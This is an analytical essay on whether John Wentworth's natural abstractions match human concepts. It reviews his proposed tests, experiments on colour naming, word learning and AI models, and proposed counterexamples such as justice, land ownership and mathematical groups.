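# The human-compatibility claim: do natural abstractions match the concepts humans use?

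## What does the human-compatibility claim say, and has it been tested directly?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that a few numbers can summarize enormous amounts of detail about the physical world, that people's ordinary concepts track those numbers, and that other minds, including AI systems, would settle on much the same concepts. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), set out the hypothesis in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He called the claim about people's concepts human-compatibility. The hypothesis mattered to him because people value trees, cars and each other, not quantum states, so anyone who hopes to specify human values for a machine needs to know whether a concept like "tree" has a definition outside human heads.

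### Abstraction as what matters far away

An abstraction, in Wentworth's sense, is a summary of part of the world that drops most of the detail and keeps the information relevant to things far away. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* gives the example of planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles. You can work out which Los Angeles streets to take without knowing the route through the Bay Area. Only the choice of highway and the rough time of arrival affect that part of the plan.

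Suppose X is the full state of a system and Y is the state of something far away in space, in time or along a chain of causes. A summary f(X) is an abstraction of X for predicting Y when P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)), which means that once you know the summary, knowing the rest of X doesn't improve your prediction of Y. The summary is low-dimensional when it consists of a handful of numbers and X consists of vastly many. Wentworth explained the general idea in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, using a series of larger and larger boundaries around the system, where the inside of each boundary affects the outside only through that boundary. The abstraction is the information that still gets through as the boundaries continue outward.

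His standard example is a box of balls that bounce without losing energy. Suppose you measure every ball's position and velocity with a tiny error. Each collision roughly doubles the error in a ball's direction, so an error of one part in a billion grows to fill the whole range of possibilities after about thirty collisions, since 2 to the power 30 is about a billion. The molecules in ordinary air collide billions of times a second, so the measurements become useless for prediction almost immediately. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box don't change as the balls bounce, and together they contain all the information in the early state that helps predict the later state.

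People use nearly the same quantities to describe a gas. For the simplest ideal gas, temperature is proportional to energy divided by the number of particles, and pressure is two thirds of energy divided by volume, so both can be calculated from the three quantities that survive. The result also depends little on the observer. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth argues that a superintelligence or an alien with a radically different mind could do no better, because any initial uncertainty, however small, grows in the same way. When asked whether pressure would still be natural for a mind that cared only about one particular particle, he answered that it would, as long as the mind had to predict the particle from data taken well beforehand.

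### Three claims, and several readings of one of them

Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three claims. *Abstractability* is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. *Human-compatibility* is the claim that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. *Convergence* is the claim that a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

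Abstractability can hold where human-compatibility fails, as it once did for the gas. People in 1700 could tell hot air from cold, which is a rough reading of energy per particle, but they had no modern concept of energy. The same three numbers summarized the air then as now, so gases were always abstractable, but human-compatibility became true of them only after physicists worked out the concepts. Even today, energy and particle number are scientific terms, and the claim concerns everyday thought. A better example is the water bottle Wentworth used in the interview. It contains an astronomical number of molecules, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid.

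Wentworth's wording varies on how much of human thought the claim covers. In the opening of the 2021 post he writes that the summaries are "exactly" the concepts people typically use, which, read literally, makes natural abstractions and human concepts the same set. In the post's summary he writes that "most" human concepts are natural, then returns to "exactly" in the next sentence. He also writes "most human concepts" in slides on the Topos Institute's website. In the AXRP interview he says that natural abstractions are "basically" the ones people use "for the most part", and that it is "totally compatible with the hypothesis" for some human concepts to miss the natural boundaries.

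A single clear misfit would refute the "exactly" version of the claim, but refuting the "most" version would take something like a census of human concepts and a rule for counting them. The rule would have to settle, for example, whether "justice" is one concept and whether it counts as much as "spoon". Wentworth has not offered such a rule.

The claim that human concepts are natural abstractions is different from the claim that humans use every natural abstraction, which is much harder to believe. One reader pointed out that if people already had all the natural abstractions, science would be easy, since discovering the right variables is most of what scientists do. Wentworth does not defend the second claim. He wrote in reply to another comment that a tribe on an equatorial island will probably never meet snow and never use that abstraction. Three researchers who reviewed his programme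 in 2023, after checking their understanding with him, also attributed only the first claim to him. They described people and machine-learning models as both using natural abstractions, without claiming that people use all of them. The first claim is the sensible reading of human-compatibility, and Wentworth's one-line version is misleading on this point.

The word "natural" is also ambiguous. Wentworth's evidence from science includes a sled on a slope: billions of variables could affect its speed, yet controlling perhaps a dozen is enough to make the speed repeatable. An early commenter replied that this supports only a *useful* abstraction hypothesis, on which compact summaries exist and predict well. On the stronger *unique* abstraction hypothesis, each phenomenon has just one natural summary, so a person and an AI would have to share it. The commenter thought the unique version was probably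 false, because rival schools exist within a single science and different cultures categorize things differently, even though human brains are nearly identical. In the gas example, once you know energy, number and volume, you can still predict a little better by tracking air currents in the box, and there may be no sharp point at which further variables stop being worth tracking.

If only the useful version is true, human-compatibility is a weak claim, because even if people's concepts are all good summaries, an AI might use other, equally good ones. Wentworth's answer relies on discreteness, the claim that natural abstractions are separate, with no continuous range of slightly different ones between them.

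### The test Wentworth proposed

The 2021 plan for testing human-compatibility was to simulate something realistic in low-level detail, compute which information about each part is relevant far away, and see whether the results are things people recognise. For example, a simulation could represent a chair as thousands of small patches of wood, with no label identifying them as a chair. If the calculation returned something like "leg" and "seat", that would support the claim.

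The middle step is the hard one. Computing it exactly means averaging over every noisy variable between the two distant parts, which is #P-hard, at least as hard as the better-known NP-hard problems. Writing down the answer is also hard, because a full table of probabilities for n patches with k possible states each has k to the power n entries. So Wentworth set out to find shortcuts first. The end product would be a "thermometer" for abstractions, an algorithm that takes any environment and returns its abstractions in a standard form. The ultimate test would be to run it on the real world and see which abstractions it returns.

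The plan has no stated standard for success, as one reviewer of the post complained. "Human-recognizable" is a generous criterion, because people may find a name for almost any compact summary of a familiar object. A fair test would need a comparison, such as with summaries of the same size produced by another compression method. Another reader worried that Wentworth might find human-like structure because he had put it there himself when he chose the simulation and the mathematics. Wentworth replied that information at a distance is a property of the universe, like conservation of energy, and doesn't depend on who writes down the equations. That is a fair answer about the quantity, but it leaves open who should judge whether the summaries match human concepts.

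A theory could also identify the right information without identifying the concepts people would recognize. For example, energy, number and volume carry the same information as three scrambled combinations of them from which you could recover all three, but nobody thinks in the scrambled combinations. Wentworth still listed this as an open problem in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, where he asks which representations are natural.

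### What the experiments found

Wentworth ran the first experiment within weeks of the plan. He generated a random network of 50,000 variables, laid out as a mesh in a plane so that most pairs were many steps apart. Each variable was a weighted sum of its parents plus independent Gaussian noise. In such a system, the covariance matrix between two regions captures all the information one region contains about the other. Singular value decomposition splits that matrix into separate channels ranked by strength, and the number of channels with non-zero strength is the number of dimensions the summary needs.

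Two distant regions of 109 and 129 variables shared at most seven dimensions and probably only three. Repeating the calculation with a different distant region gave at most eight, and again probably three. The count ranges from roughly 3 to 10 depending on the threshold used to separate signal from rounding error. The two strongest summary variables were almost the same in both cases, with correlations of about 0.996. When Wentworth enlarged a region, its summary did not grow, even though its boundary did.

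This is decent evidence for abstractability in a toy world. It has no bearing on human-compatibility, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network, so there was nothing to compare the three summary variables with.

In the comments under the 2021 post, Wentworth suggested an experiment that would have come closer to testing the claim directly. It would simulate realistic objects, each built from many small elements, and compute the Jacobian, the matrix J that records how much each variable at the end changes when you nudge each variable at the start. If the initial errors are small, the final errors are J times the initial ones. A J with only a few large singular values would mean that only a few combinations of the starting variables still matter later. Wentworth guessed that each of those combinations would pick out the positions and momenta of the elements of one recognisable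 object. He added that the system must not be chaotic and that the objects must not all be perfectly rigid, since the result is guaranteed for rigid bodies.

A commenter tried it with a simple particle simulation. The code was too slow at first, but a better version could run more than 1,000 steps with hundreds of particles. The values in the matrix then exploded, even for an arrangement that looked stable. Wentworth suspected that the motion was chaotic at the microscopic level even though it looked smooth. The exchange ended without any finding about objects.

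The larger plan also failed because of chaos. In September 2021 Wentworth reported that his linear methods had run "straight into a brick wall". A linear approximation describes only a small neighbourhood of a system's possible states, but the information that chaos erases depends on the system's whole path, including parts far outside that neighbourhood. The methods therefore cannot handle the hypothesis's own best example, the box of balls, because chaos is what singles out energy, number and volume there.

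Wentworth went back to theory, and in 2023 the three reviewers called it worrying that there had been no major experiment almost two years after the announcement. Testing was the original reason for building the theory, and three times in 2021 he had sounded optimistic about running an experiment soon. He replied that he had run some fairly simple checks the previous summer on small networks trained to read handwritten digits. His aim was to find the right answers quickly, not to produce an impressive proof, and the details he had yet to work out were exactly those where it is hard to know whether an experiment measures the right thing. This is a defensible way to do research, but it left the human-compatibility claim about as untested as it had been in 2021.

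*The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) describes the closest thing to a direct test, an image editor that Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell spent three to four months on in late 2023 and early 2024. They looked inside a standard image-generating network for natural latents, their newer mathematical version of these summaries. They hoped natural latents would match human concepts better than earlier methods did, so that changing one would feel like changing a thing in the picture. The editor "did not work very well", and Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake". In the comments he rated it about as successful as the earlier trial on digits. The standard for success had risen from moving anything at all in a natural way to moving one person's head.

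This failure does not refute the claim. The pair deliberately took the easiest and hackiest option at each step, so the fault may lie in the shortcuts, the network or the theory. Wentworth's main regret was that they learned so little from the project about which it was. Several weeks of work on fluid mechanics in 2024 also yielded nothing notable, but the field offers a good test. Engineers now choose by hand which summary quantities a fluid simulator should track, and an algorithm that made the same choices unaided would be real evidence that natural abstractions match human concepts.

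By the end of 2025 Wentworth had moved on to looking for the next piece of theory, partly by studying how trained networks represent the world, and he reported no test of human-compatibility. As of December 2026 there appears to be no published experiment that computes the summaries of a realistic system and compares them with human concepts. The limited evidence for the claim is indirect and comes from how people learn words, how languages divide up the world, and what neural networks represent.

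## What evidence is there that human concepts follow the structure of the world?

There is no direct test of human-compatibility, so the case for it rests on how often minds agree. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn words from a handful of examples, that neural networks contain structure people can interpret, and that different networks resemble one another inside. The resemblance between networks isn't evidence about human concepts, because two networks could share a concept that no person has. The first two observations do involve human concepts, but minds can agree because they have similar brains or because one learned from the other. Neither cause would show that the concept comes from the world.

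### Learning a word from a few examples

Wentworth observed on AXRP that babies can learn a concept such as "apple" from one or two examples. A learner with no expectations would need a label for every possible image, because the label on one image would reveal nothing about the others. An image of n bits can take 2^n forms, and a classifier for "apple" gives a yes or a no to each, so there are 2^(2^n) possible classifiers. For an image of a million bits, the number of labels needed, 2^n, has about 300,000 digits.

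He and Lorell develop the argument in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*. They infer that a child does nearly all the learning before hearing the word, by sorting experience into clusters without labels. The child then only has to find out which word goes with which cluster. Choosing one cluster out of a thousand takes about ten bits, which a single clear example can supply.

Wentworth and Lorell tried the first stage on a standard dataset of about 150 iris flowers, each described by four measurements. They ran a clustering algorithm twice from different starting points. A flower's cluster label carried about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing the label from one run left only about 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the label from the other. So two learners can arrive at nearly the same clusters without exchanging information. However, both runs used the same algorithm and the same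 four measurements, which people had chosen. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that real learners would first have to agree on which features to measure. They hope that this agreement ultimately rests on a shared sense of what is near what in space and time.

The counting argument establishes that children consider very few meanings for a new word, but not why they consider those few. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) give the example of a child who might take "dog" to mean dogs if first seen before next Monday and cats if first seen later. They write that a learner can rule this out in advance because it matches no natural concept "that the learner possesses". On this account, the restriction comes from the learner's own concepts. If every member of a species were born with the same thousand bizarre concepts, its children would learn words from its adults just as quickly as ours do. Fast word learning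 is therefore to be expected if human concepts are natural, but also if people merely share them.

Evolution shaped human brains in this world, so even inborn concepts should partly reflect it. But evolution favoured concepts that helped a large primate active by day to survive and breed, which is a narrower standard than predicting things far away.

The restriction may not be inborn either. Young children tend to assume that a new noun refers to things of the same shape, rather than the same colour or texture. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which learns at several levels of generality at once, to suggest how a child could acquire this bias. A child who notices that balls share a shape, and that cups do too, can infer that objects of the same kind generally share a shape. The child can then learn a new kind from one example. This reduces the need for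 a large inborn stock of concepts. But if children learn the bias from how adults use nouns, we still need to explain why adults group things by shape.

### Colour names across languages

Speakers of unrelated languages have the same kind of brain but learned to speak from different people, so comparing languages helps to separate biology from culture. The best data are on colour. The World Color Survey asked native speakers of 110 languages, all from non-industrialised societies, to name the same 330 colour chips. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) added American English to these data and measured how close each language's colour vocabulary comes to the best possible one.

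They treated naming as a game. A speaker has a colour in mind, somewhat vaguely, and says a word, and a listener uses the word to guess the colour. A vocabulary with one word for everything is very simple and useless, while one with 330 words is precise and cumbersome. The information bottleneck, a general method for compressing data while keeping what is relevant, finds the best compromises by minimising

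I(M;W) − β · I(W;Y).

The first term measures the vocabulary's complexity, which is how much information the word W carries about the speaker's mental state M. The second measures accuracy, which is how much information the word gives the listener about the colour Y. β sets how much accuracy counts. When β is 1 or less, the best vocabulary has a single word, and as β grows without limit, every chip has its own word.

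Every language in the sample came close to the theoretical limit, with an average shortfall of 0.18, against 0.70 under an older theory that measured complexity by counting colour terms. The ideal vocabularies also resembled the real ones. On a dissimilarity measure where zero means identical, languages differed from their ideal counterparts by an average of 0.18, against 0.47 for the older theory. Zaslavsky and colleagues calculated these scores on languages they had left out when fitting the model, and they adjusted only β between languages.

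That is an impressive result, but much of what went into the calculation was already human. The researchers placed the chips in CIELAB, a colour space designed to match how different two colours look to people. They set the vagueness of the speaker's mental state from the distance at which people can comfortably tell two colours apart. They used the naming data itself to estimate how often speakers need to talk about each colour. The physics of light and surfaces affects the calculation only through human vision, so the ideal vocabularies would be different for a bee, which sees ultraviolet. The study shows that languages compress human colour experience efficiently, but not whether that experience follows natural divisions in the world.

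The result also bears on whether each phenomenon has a single natural summary. Each setting of β has a different ideal vocabulary, and real languages sit at different points along the curve. A language with few colour terms can be about as efficient as one with many, though their words don't translate one for one. New categories appear suddenly as β rises, which gives some support to Wentworth's idea that abstractions come as separate options. But several options are good at once, so colour fits the "useful" version of the hypothesis better than the "unique" one.

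Later work has found the same efficiency well beyond colour. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) lists names for containers and animals, personal pronouns, and grammatical markers of number, tense and evidentiality (how the speaker knows something). This range is a reason for caution, because pronouns depend on who is talking to whom. A vocabulary can therefore be efficient without marking any division in nature that a mind outside the conversation would care about.

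Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained pairs of neural networks to play a similar game. One network saw a target chip and sent one of 1,024 meaningless symbols, and the other had to pick the target from two chips. The networks never saw a human colour word. In 60 successful games, they invented vocabularies about as efficient as human ones, and about as simple. When the experimenters let them send increasingly continuous signals, the vocabularies grew more complex and eventually stopped being efficient. So near-optimal naming seems to come from having to divide a colour space into separate words. The experiment shows that human words aren't needed to divide human colour space efficiently. But because these networks also received their colours as CIELAB coordinates, it can't show whether a creature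 with other senses would divide the world in the same way.

Macaques allow a sharper comparison because they encode colour in nearly the same way as people but have no language. In *The origin of color categories*, Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024) showed four macaques a colour, waited under a second, and rewarded them for picking the exact match from four options. If an animal has a colour category, its mistakes should lean towards the category's centre. Similar tasks reveal four categories in English speakers. Over 209,456 trials, the macaques at first seemed to share two categories, a peach and a teal, but the researchers used a more careful model to trace this pattern to unevenness in their colour space. The animals had no categories in common, although one seemed to have a category of its own. Garside and colleagues conclude that people need language, or something like it, to arrive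 at shared colour categories.

Other evidence points the other way. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* describes a classic experiment in which pigeons switched from one colour match to another at about the same hues, even after training on different colours. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* notes that babies who can't yet talk also pay more attention to a colour change that crosses a category border. Garside and colleagues answer that the babies were at least several months old and had already had considerable exposure to their culture. Their own task has a weakness too, because the four categories it finds in people (pink, orange, green and blue) don't match the basic colour words neatly. Still, the macaques saw the same light with nearly the same eyes as people and didn't settle on our categories or any others, so at least for colour, the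 world and the eye together don't seem to be enough to determine the categories.

Colour may be an unusually hard case for the hypothesis, because hues vary continuously. Wentworth's argument applies much better to things like dogs, whose properties tend to occur together, so that fur, four legs and barking help you predict each other.

### Comparing people with AI models

The evidence for objects comes largely from AI models. In *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. They used 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects to derive 66 dimensions that accounted for the models' choices. People could interpret the dimensions, and objects clustered along them much as they do in human judgements.

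Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, found a less complete match. They digitised three classic studies from the 1970s, in which people had rated how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories such as furniture, birds and fruit. They then collected each item's embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a word, from more than 40 models. They used the k-means algorithm to sort the embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories. The clusters' agreement with the human categories averaged about 0.55 at the models' best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match.

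Within a category the match was much worse. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. If a model's concept of a bird had the same structure, "robin" should lie closer to "bird" in its embeddings than "penguin" does. The correlation between this closeness and human ratings of typicality was below 0.2 for most models, and the best result Shani and colleagues highlight was 0.38, for BERT, an older and much smaller model. Distance between two word embeddings is a crude stand-in for a concept, though, and a model might do better if asked which bird was more typical. The study also left out the leading commercial models because their embeddings are not public.

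Shani and colleagues also report that the models' clusters balance compactness and preserved meaning better than human categories do. They take this as a deep difference between the two kinds of mind. But they measure lost meaning by how spread out each cluster is in the model's own embeddings, and k-means, the method that produced the models' clusters, is designed to minimize that spread. Human categories were therefore very unlikely to score better, so the result gives little reason to think that people's concepts are worse summaries of the world.

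A more basic problem with all these comparisons is that the models could be matching human concepts by copying them. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and image models learn from photographs that people took and often labelled. Word2Vec, a simple system from 2013 that learns only which words tend to appear near each other, did about as well on the human categories as modern models did. A learner can therefore match those categories using only patterns in human text, without discovering anything about birds or furniture.

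Colour naming clearly shows language models copying human categories from text. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) compared GPT-4's colour names with those of 103 English and 51 Russian speakers. When prompted in Russian, GPT-4 divided blue and purple into lighter and darker categories, as Russian speakers do. The colours were the same in both languages, so the difference must have come from the text. The copying is less exact for less familiar examples. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models that handle both images and text agree well with people on prototypical colours but diverge on others, and may name the same colour differently depending on the object.

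In *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) gave language models invented colour vocabularies that started out random. In each round, the model learned from the previous round's answers, much as each generation learns a language from the one before. The vocabularies became more efficient, as they do when people do the same task. However, most models drifted to very simple systems, and only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the wide range found in human languages. These results are evidence of a general tendency towards efficient naming, but weaker evidence about where the categories come from, because the models had already read a great deal about colour.

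### Learners that had no human text to copy

A cleaner test needs a learner that never saw human descriptions. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself, with the rules but no human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether simple regressions could predict human chess concepts from the program's internal activity. The regressions could predict many concepts, including material balance and aspects of king safety, and the predictions became more accurate as training went on.

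The AlphaZero study is probably the best evidence that a mind can reach human concepts without learning them from humans. But the researchers looked for concepts they already had, so the study couldn't show how much of AlphaZero's thinking falls outside them. Chess is also a human invention whose pieces and goal are already defined, whereas a mind in the physical world has to work out for itself what the objects are.

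In *Automated Discovery of Fundamental Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained networks on videos of moving systems and estimated how many variables were needed to predict what happened next. A physicist would describe a double pendulum with four variables: the angles of its two arms and the speeds at which those angles change. The method's estimate was close, at about 4.7. Two of the variables it found roughly matched the angles, but nobody could interpret the other two, and retraining produced different variables each time. The small number supports abstractability, since a few variables did replace a whole video. It is weaker evidence for human-compatibility, because nothing in the training favored angles and speeds over some scrambled combination of them.

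In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found an even wider gap between predicting well and using human concepts. They trained a model on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict accurately where a planet would go next. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet and looked for the simplest formula that fitted its answers. The formula did not resemble Newton's law of gravity, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

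This result is awkward for Wentworth because Newtonian force is about as good a summary of an orbit as anyone could ask for, yet a learner under strong pressure to predict orbits managed without it. You could object that force is a scientific concept while the claim is about everyday ones, and that Kepler also described the orbits accurately before anybody had Newton's law. A wider range of tasks might have led the model to the concept, since the same force also governs falling apples and tides. If so, whether a learner arrives at our concepts depends on how much of the world it has to deal with.

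### Other explanations for the agreement

A rival account from 2026 compares concepts to body shapes. Sharks and dolphins look alike because both have to move fast through water, even though their ancestors were very different. Squid also live in water, but they have no backbone and their shape is different. On this view, minds share concepts when they have similar data, senses, tasks and internal machinery. The agreement is real, but it could disappear if one of those conditions changes.

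Image classifiers suggest that human-like concepts depend on the learner as well as on the world. A classifier may agree with people about ordinary photographs of apples, but a change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice can make it classify an apple as a toaster. When researchers trained classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once, the remaining errors became much more like human ones. For example, to make a classifier mistake a cloud for a mountain, an attacker had to give the cloud a dark outline so that the white inside looked like snow. The researchers had changed only how the classifiers processed the photographs, not the photographs themselves.

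Wentworth could reasonably reply, however, that faint changes to individual pixels are the kind of detail that is lost with distance, and that a low-resolution copy removes. The original classifier relied on information that a natural abstraction would leave out, and the new training made it stop. On that reading, the experiment supports the hypothesis, although it also shows that a learner can perform well on ordinary images without finding the natural abstraction.

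A second argument from 2026 is that models learn the world as people measure it. People decide what to photograph and from what angle, and they build satellites and medical scanners to detect what their theories treat as important. Adding datasets covers more of the world, but each one still comes from human instruments and choices.

The argument is strong against anyone who takes a match between people and photo-trained models as proof that both have found categories that exist in nature. It is weaker as a general objection, because instruments often record things their builders didn't expect, and a photo of a tree captures the tree's structure whatever the photographer believes about trees. But it does rule out counting each new model trained on the same internet as independent evidence. Forty language models that agree with people about furniture have all learned from much the same text,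 so together they provide little more evidence than one.

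## Which human concepts seem not to be natural abstractions?

If human concepts follow the structure of the world, the most likely exceptions are concepts that people have revised, that only some cultures use, or that depend on human instincts and institutions. Critics have proposed examples of each, and Wentworth has answered most of them. No single example can refute the claim that most human concepts are natural abstractions, but to answer the examples, Wentworth has to specify what would count as an exception.

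### Whales and fish

Some biblical texts seem to class whales as fish. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested to Wentworth that people had used the wrong abstraction and later changed their minds. Wentworth disagreed that the abstraction was wrong. He thinks of a concept as a cluster of similar things, which can be well defined without a sharp edge. You can describe the average fish, and the main ways in which fish vary, without a rule that settles every borderline case. A whale is at the edge of both the fish cluster and the mammal cluster, and it can belong partly to each. Thinking of it as a fish helps you predict its body shape, and thinking of it as a mammal helps you predict its metabolism and genes. Wentworth said that once biologists could read genetic code, ancestry became a more useful basis for classification for most of their purposes.

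This answer works, and the real history supports it better than his version does. The Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus reclassified whales as mammals in 1758, about two centuries before anyone could read a genome. Whales breathe with lungs, have warm blood and suckle their young, and those properties occur together in thousands of species. So anyone who looks inside a whale has a reason to group it with cows. But almost any word could refer to a cluster with unclear edges, so the answer is informative only where you can say in advance which properties should occur together.

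The concept of a vegetable fits the human-compatibility claim less well. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes, because the law should follow the word's ordinary meaning rather than its botanical one. Tomatoes, carrots and lettuce have little in common except how cooks use them, so if they form a cluster, human purposes helped to create it.

### Concepts that depend on tools and purposes

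Kaj Sotala, in a comment on Wentworth's 2021 post, argued that people in the same environment develop different concepts when they have different jobs or tools. His best example was Pacific navigation. A traditional navigator tracks a voyage between two islands by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook the third island for an emergency refuge, even though it sometimes doesn't exist. The navigators, in turn, found it extremely hard to see what a map drawn from above represented.

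Wentworth answered that values affect which abstractions you use but not which ones are available. An alien that observes Earth but cares about nothing on its surface will probably lack the concept of a tree, just as an alien that has never seen Earth would. But no alien will have a concept that only nearly matches "tree".

This is half right for the navigators. Both methods, the imaginary island and the map, track how far the boat has gone and in which direction. A method that ignored this information would lose boats, so the information is natural. But the two methods encode it differently, and people who knew one encoding could barely understand the other. Human-compatibility is a claim about the concepts people think in, so agreement about the underlying information isn't enough to establish it.

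Sotala's other example was land ownership. American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, to any height. After the invention of the aeroplane, this would have let any landowner block flights overhead, so the law changed. Sotala took this to mean that the concept existed to serve a purpose, and that people changed it when it got in the way of fast travel. Wentworth thought that only the definition had changed. He compared a definition to a box drawn around a cluster of points. The box almost never matches the cluster exactly, so people correct it when an odd case turns up.

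The distinction between a concept and its definition is sound for physical things. When people put wood under a microscope and found cells, they learned a new fact about the same things they had always called trees. But no comparable examination could show whether owning land included owning the air 10,000 feet above it, so people had to weigh landowners' interests against travellers' and choose. If Wentworth can always say that the true concept lay behind the definition, and gives no independent way to find it, no change of definition could count against his view.

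In another reply with a similar effect, Wentworth agreed with a reader's suggestion that an unnatural concept can become natural when influential agents use it, because it then helps to predict things far away. This is true of ownership, since knowing who owns a field helps you predict who will plough it and who can sell it. But a commenter in a later discussion gave the metre as an example of a concept that isn't natural. Other cultures measured in cubits and stadia, and only distance itself is common to them all. Yet rulers and road signs across the world now depend on the metre, so the rule Wentworth accepted makes it natural too. The same rule would make nearly any concept natural once people had built institutions around it, and the human-compatibility claim would then be true of those concepts for an uninteresting reason.

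### Justice and human values

One reader argued that other kinds of mind can share a human concept only if it depends mostly on the thing it refers to, rather than on the history or biology of the people who use it. The concept of a tree probably meets this condition. The concept of justice may partly meet it, since any agents who deal with one another repeatedly have to handle cheating and divide gains, and game theory may single out a few solutions. But human ideas of justice also depend on complicated social instincts that arose through a long series of evolutionary accidents. A mind without that history might have no reason to form the same concept.

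A possible reply is that trees are also products of evolutionary accidents, yet they have compact summaries. An outsider could then learn human values by studying humans, just as it could learn branching patterns by studying trees. However, branching is visible, whereas values are hard to infer from behaviour unless you already share much of human psychology. The reply also weakens the claim, because an alien could form a concept of "what humans call justice", as an anthropologist does with an unfamiliar taboo, without ever using the concept of justice to think about anything else.

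Wentworth separates human values from their inputs, the things people care about. For example, two people can mean the same thing by "liberty" but disagree about how much safety to give up for it. A summary of his work said he gave a probability of about 70% that systems trained to predict would end up with a simple representation of human values. He corrected it, saying that the 70% was for the inputs being natural abstractions and the wider hypothesis being true, and that he had since raised it to at least 85%. He was less certain that the values themselves are natural, mainly because cultures differ so widely.

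The distinction works well for trees, cars and other people. It helps less with justice, because justice is itself one of the things people care about. Whether 85% is reasonable depends on what share of the inputs resemble trees rather than justice.

### Numbers and mathematical structures

Mathematical concepts pose the opposite problem, because they seem natural but don't fit Wentworth's definition. One example is the group, a set with a well-behaved rule for combining any two of its members. The quarter-turns of a square form a group, because one turn followed by another always amounts to a single turn. On AXRP, Wentworth called groups "clearly very natural abstractions" and admitted that his framework doesn't handle them at all.

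The framework defines an abstraction by the information one part of the world carries about a distant part, but a mathematical group isn't located anywhere. Counting is a partial exception, since the number of balls in the box is one of the three quantities that remain predictable despite chaos. But this only makes the number of those balls an abstraction, and doesn't explain why the number seven or the idea of a prime is natural. Wentworth expects to extend the framework with category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures through the relations between them, though he wasn't sure that anyone alive understands it well enough.

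The definition doesn't imply that mathematical concepts such as groups are natural. This is a fault in the definition, not evidence that these concepts are unnatural. So Wentworth must be relying on intuition when he counts groups as natural, and he says that a good theory should match what people intuitively regard as abstractions. This is a normal way to develop a theory, but if theorists keep adjusting the definition until it includes the concepts people find natural, they build in part of the match with human concepts and can't present that part as a discovery.

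### Are there gaps between concepts?

Wentworth's replies about tools and values depend on concepts being discrete. If concepts instead shade into one another, goals and culture could produce many slightly different versions of each concept, and nothing would make any one of them the natural version.

One commenter used an analogy from image compression to suggest that concepts should vary continuously with a mind's values, senses, training and ways of thinking. Suppose you have to send a picture of a dog, 256 pixels square, using only 100 colours and with as little error as possible. The best choice of colours would shift slightly if the picture or the way you measured error changed slightly.

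Wentworth answered with the example of a scatter of points that forms six clumps, in two rows of three. Different clustering algorithms will disagree a little about the centre of each clump and where stray points belong. But each will find six clumps, two rows, three columns or, if the algorithm is poor, perhaps one big clump. There is no continuous series of groupings between six clumps and one for them to find.

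The analogy is convincing because the points were already in clumps. If they were spread evenly, many algorithms would still divide them into groups, but the boundaries would depend on the algorithm. So discrete categories are plausible for dogs and cats but doubtful for hues. One reader described a case in between, where about eight characteristics of plant species, including seed size, height and leaf thickness, can be compressed into two dimensions that contain about 80% of the variation. It isn't obvious why a mind should use two dimensions rather than one or three.

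Limited memory is another reason human concepts might not match natural abstractions. As another reader pointed out, the best way to compress something without losing information doesn't depend on what you care about, but the best way to compress it with some loss does. If a natural summary is too large for a human brain, people have to leave some of it out, and their goals will affect which parts. Wentworth replied that people can refer to a summary without having all of it in their heads. Nobody can memorise the typical DNA sequence of a kind of tree, but people can discuss it, reason about it and learn more about it. That explains how two people can refer to the same thing, but they may still use different shortened versions when they make everyday predictions.

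### Do people who share a word share a concept?

Wentworth said on AXRP that you can recognise a word with no natural abstraction behind it when people who use the word keep confusing each other, because they don't have quite the same concept. This test is useful because you can apply it without first computing what information is relevant far away.

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured how much people's concepts differ. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and asked half of them about ten animals and half about ten politicians. Each person had one target, such as "finch", and answered 36 questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Participants answered every question twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time, so they weren't just guessing.

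Marti and colleagues then used a statistical model to group people who gave similar answers. The model adds a group only if doing so explains the answers much better. It found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. They also applied a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed, and concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants in the population. The chance that two random people shared a concept of an animal ranged from about 14% to 70%, depending on the animal.

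People were mostly unaware of this. When they guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer, they said about two thirds on most questions, whatever the true figure was. Even when almost nobody shared their answer, they tended to think they were in the majority.

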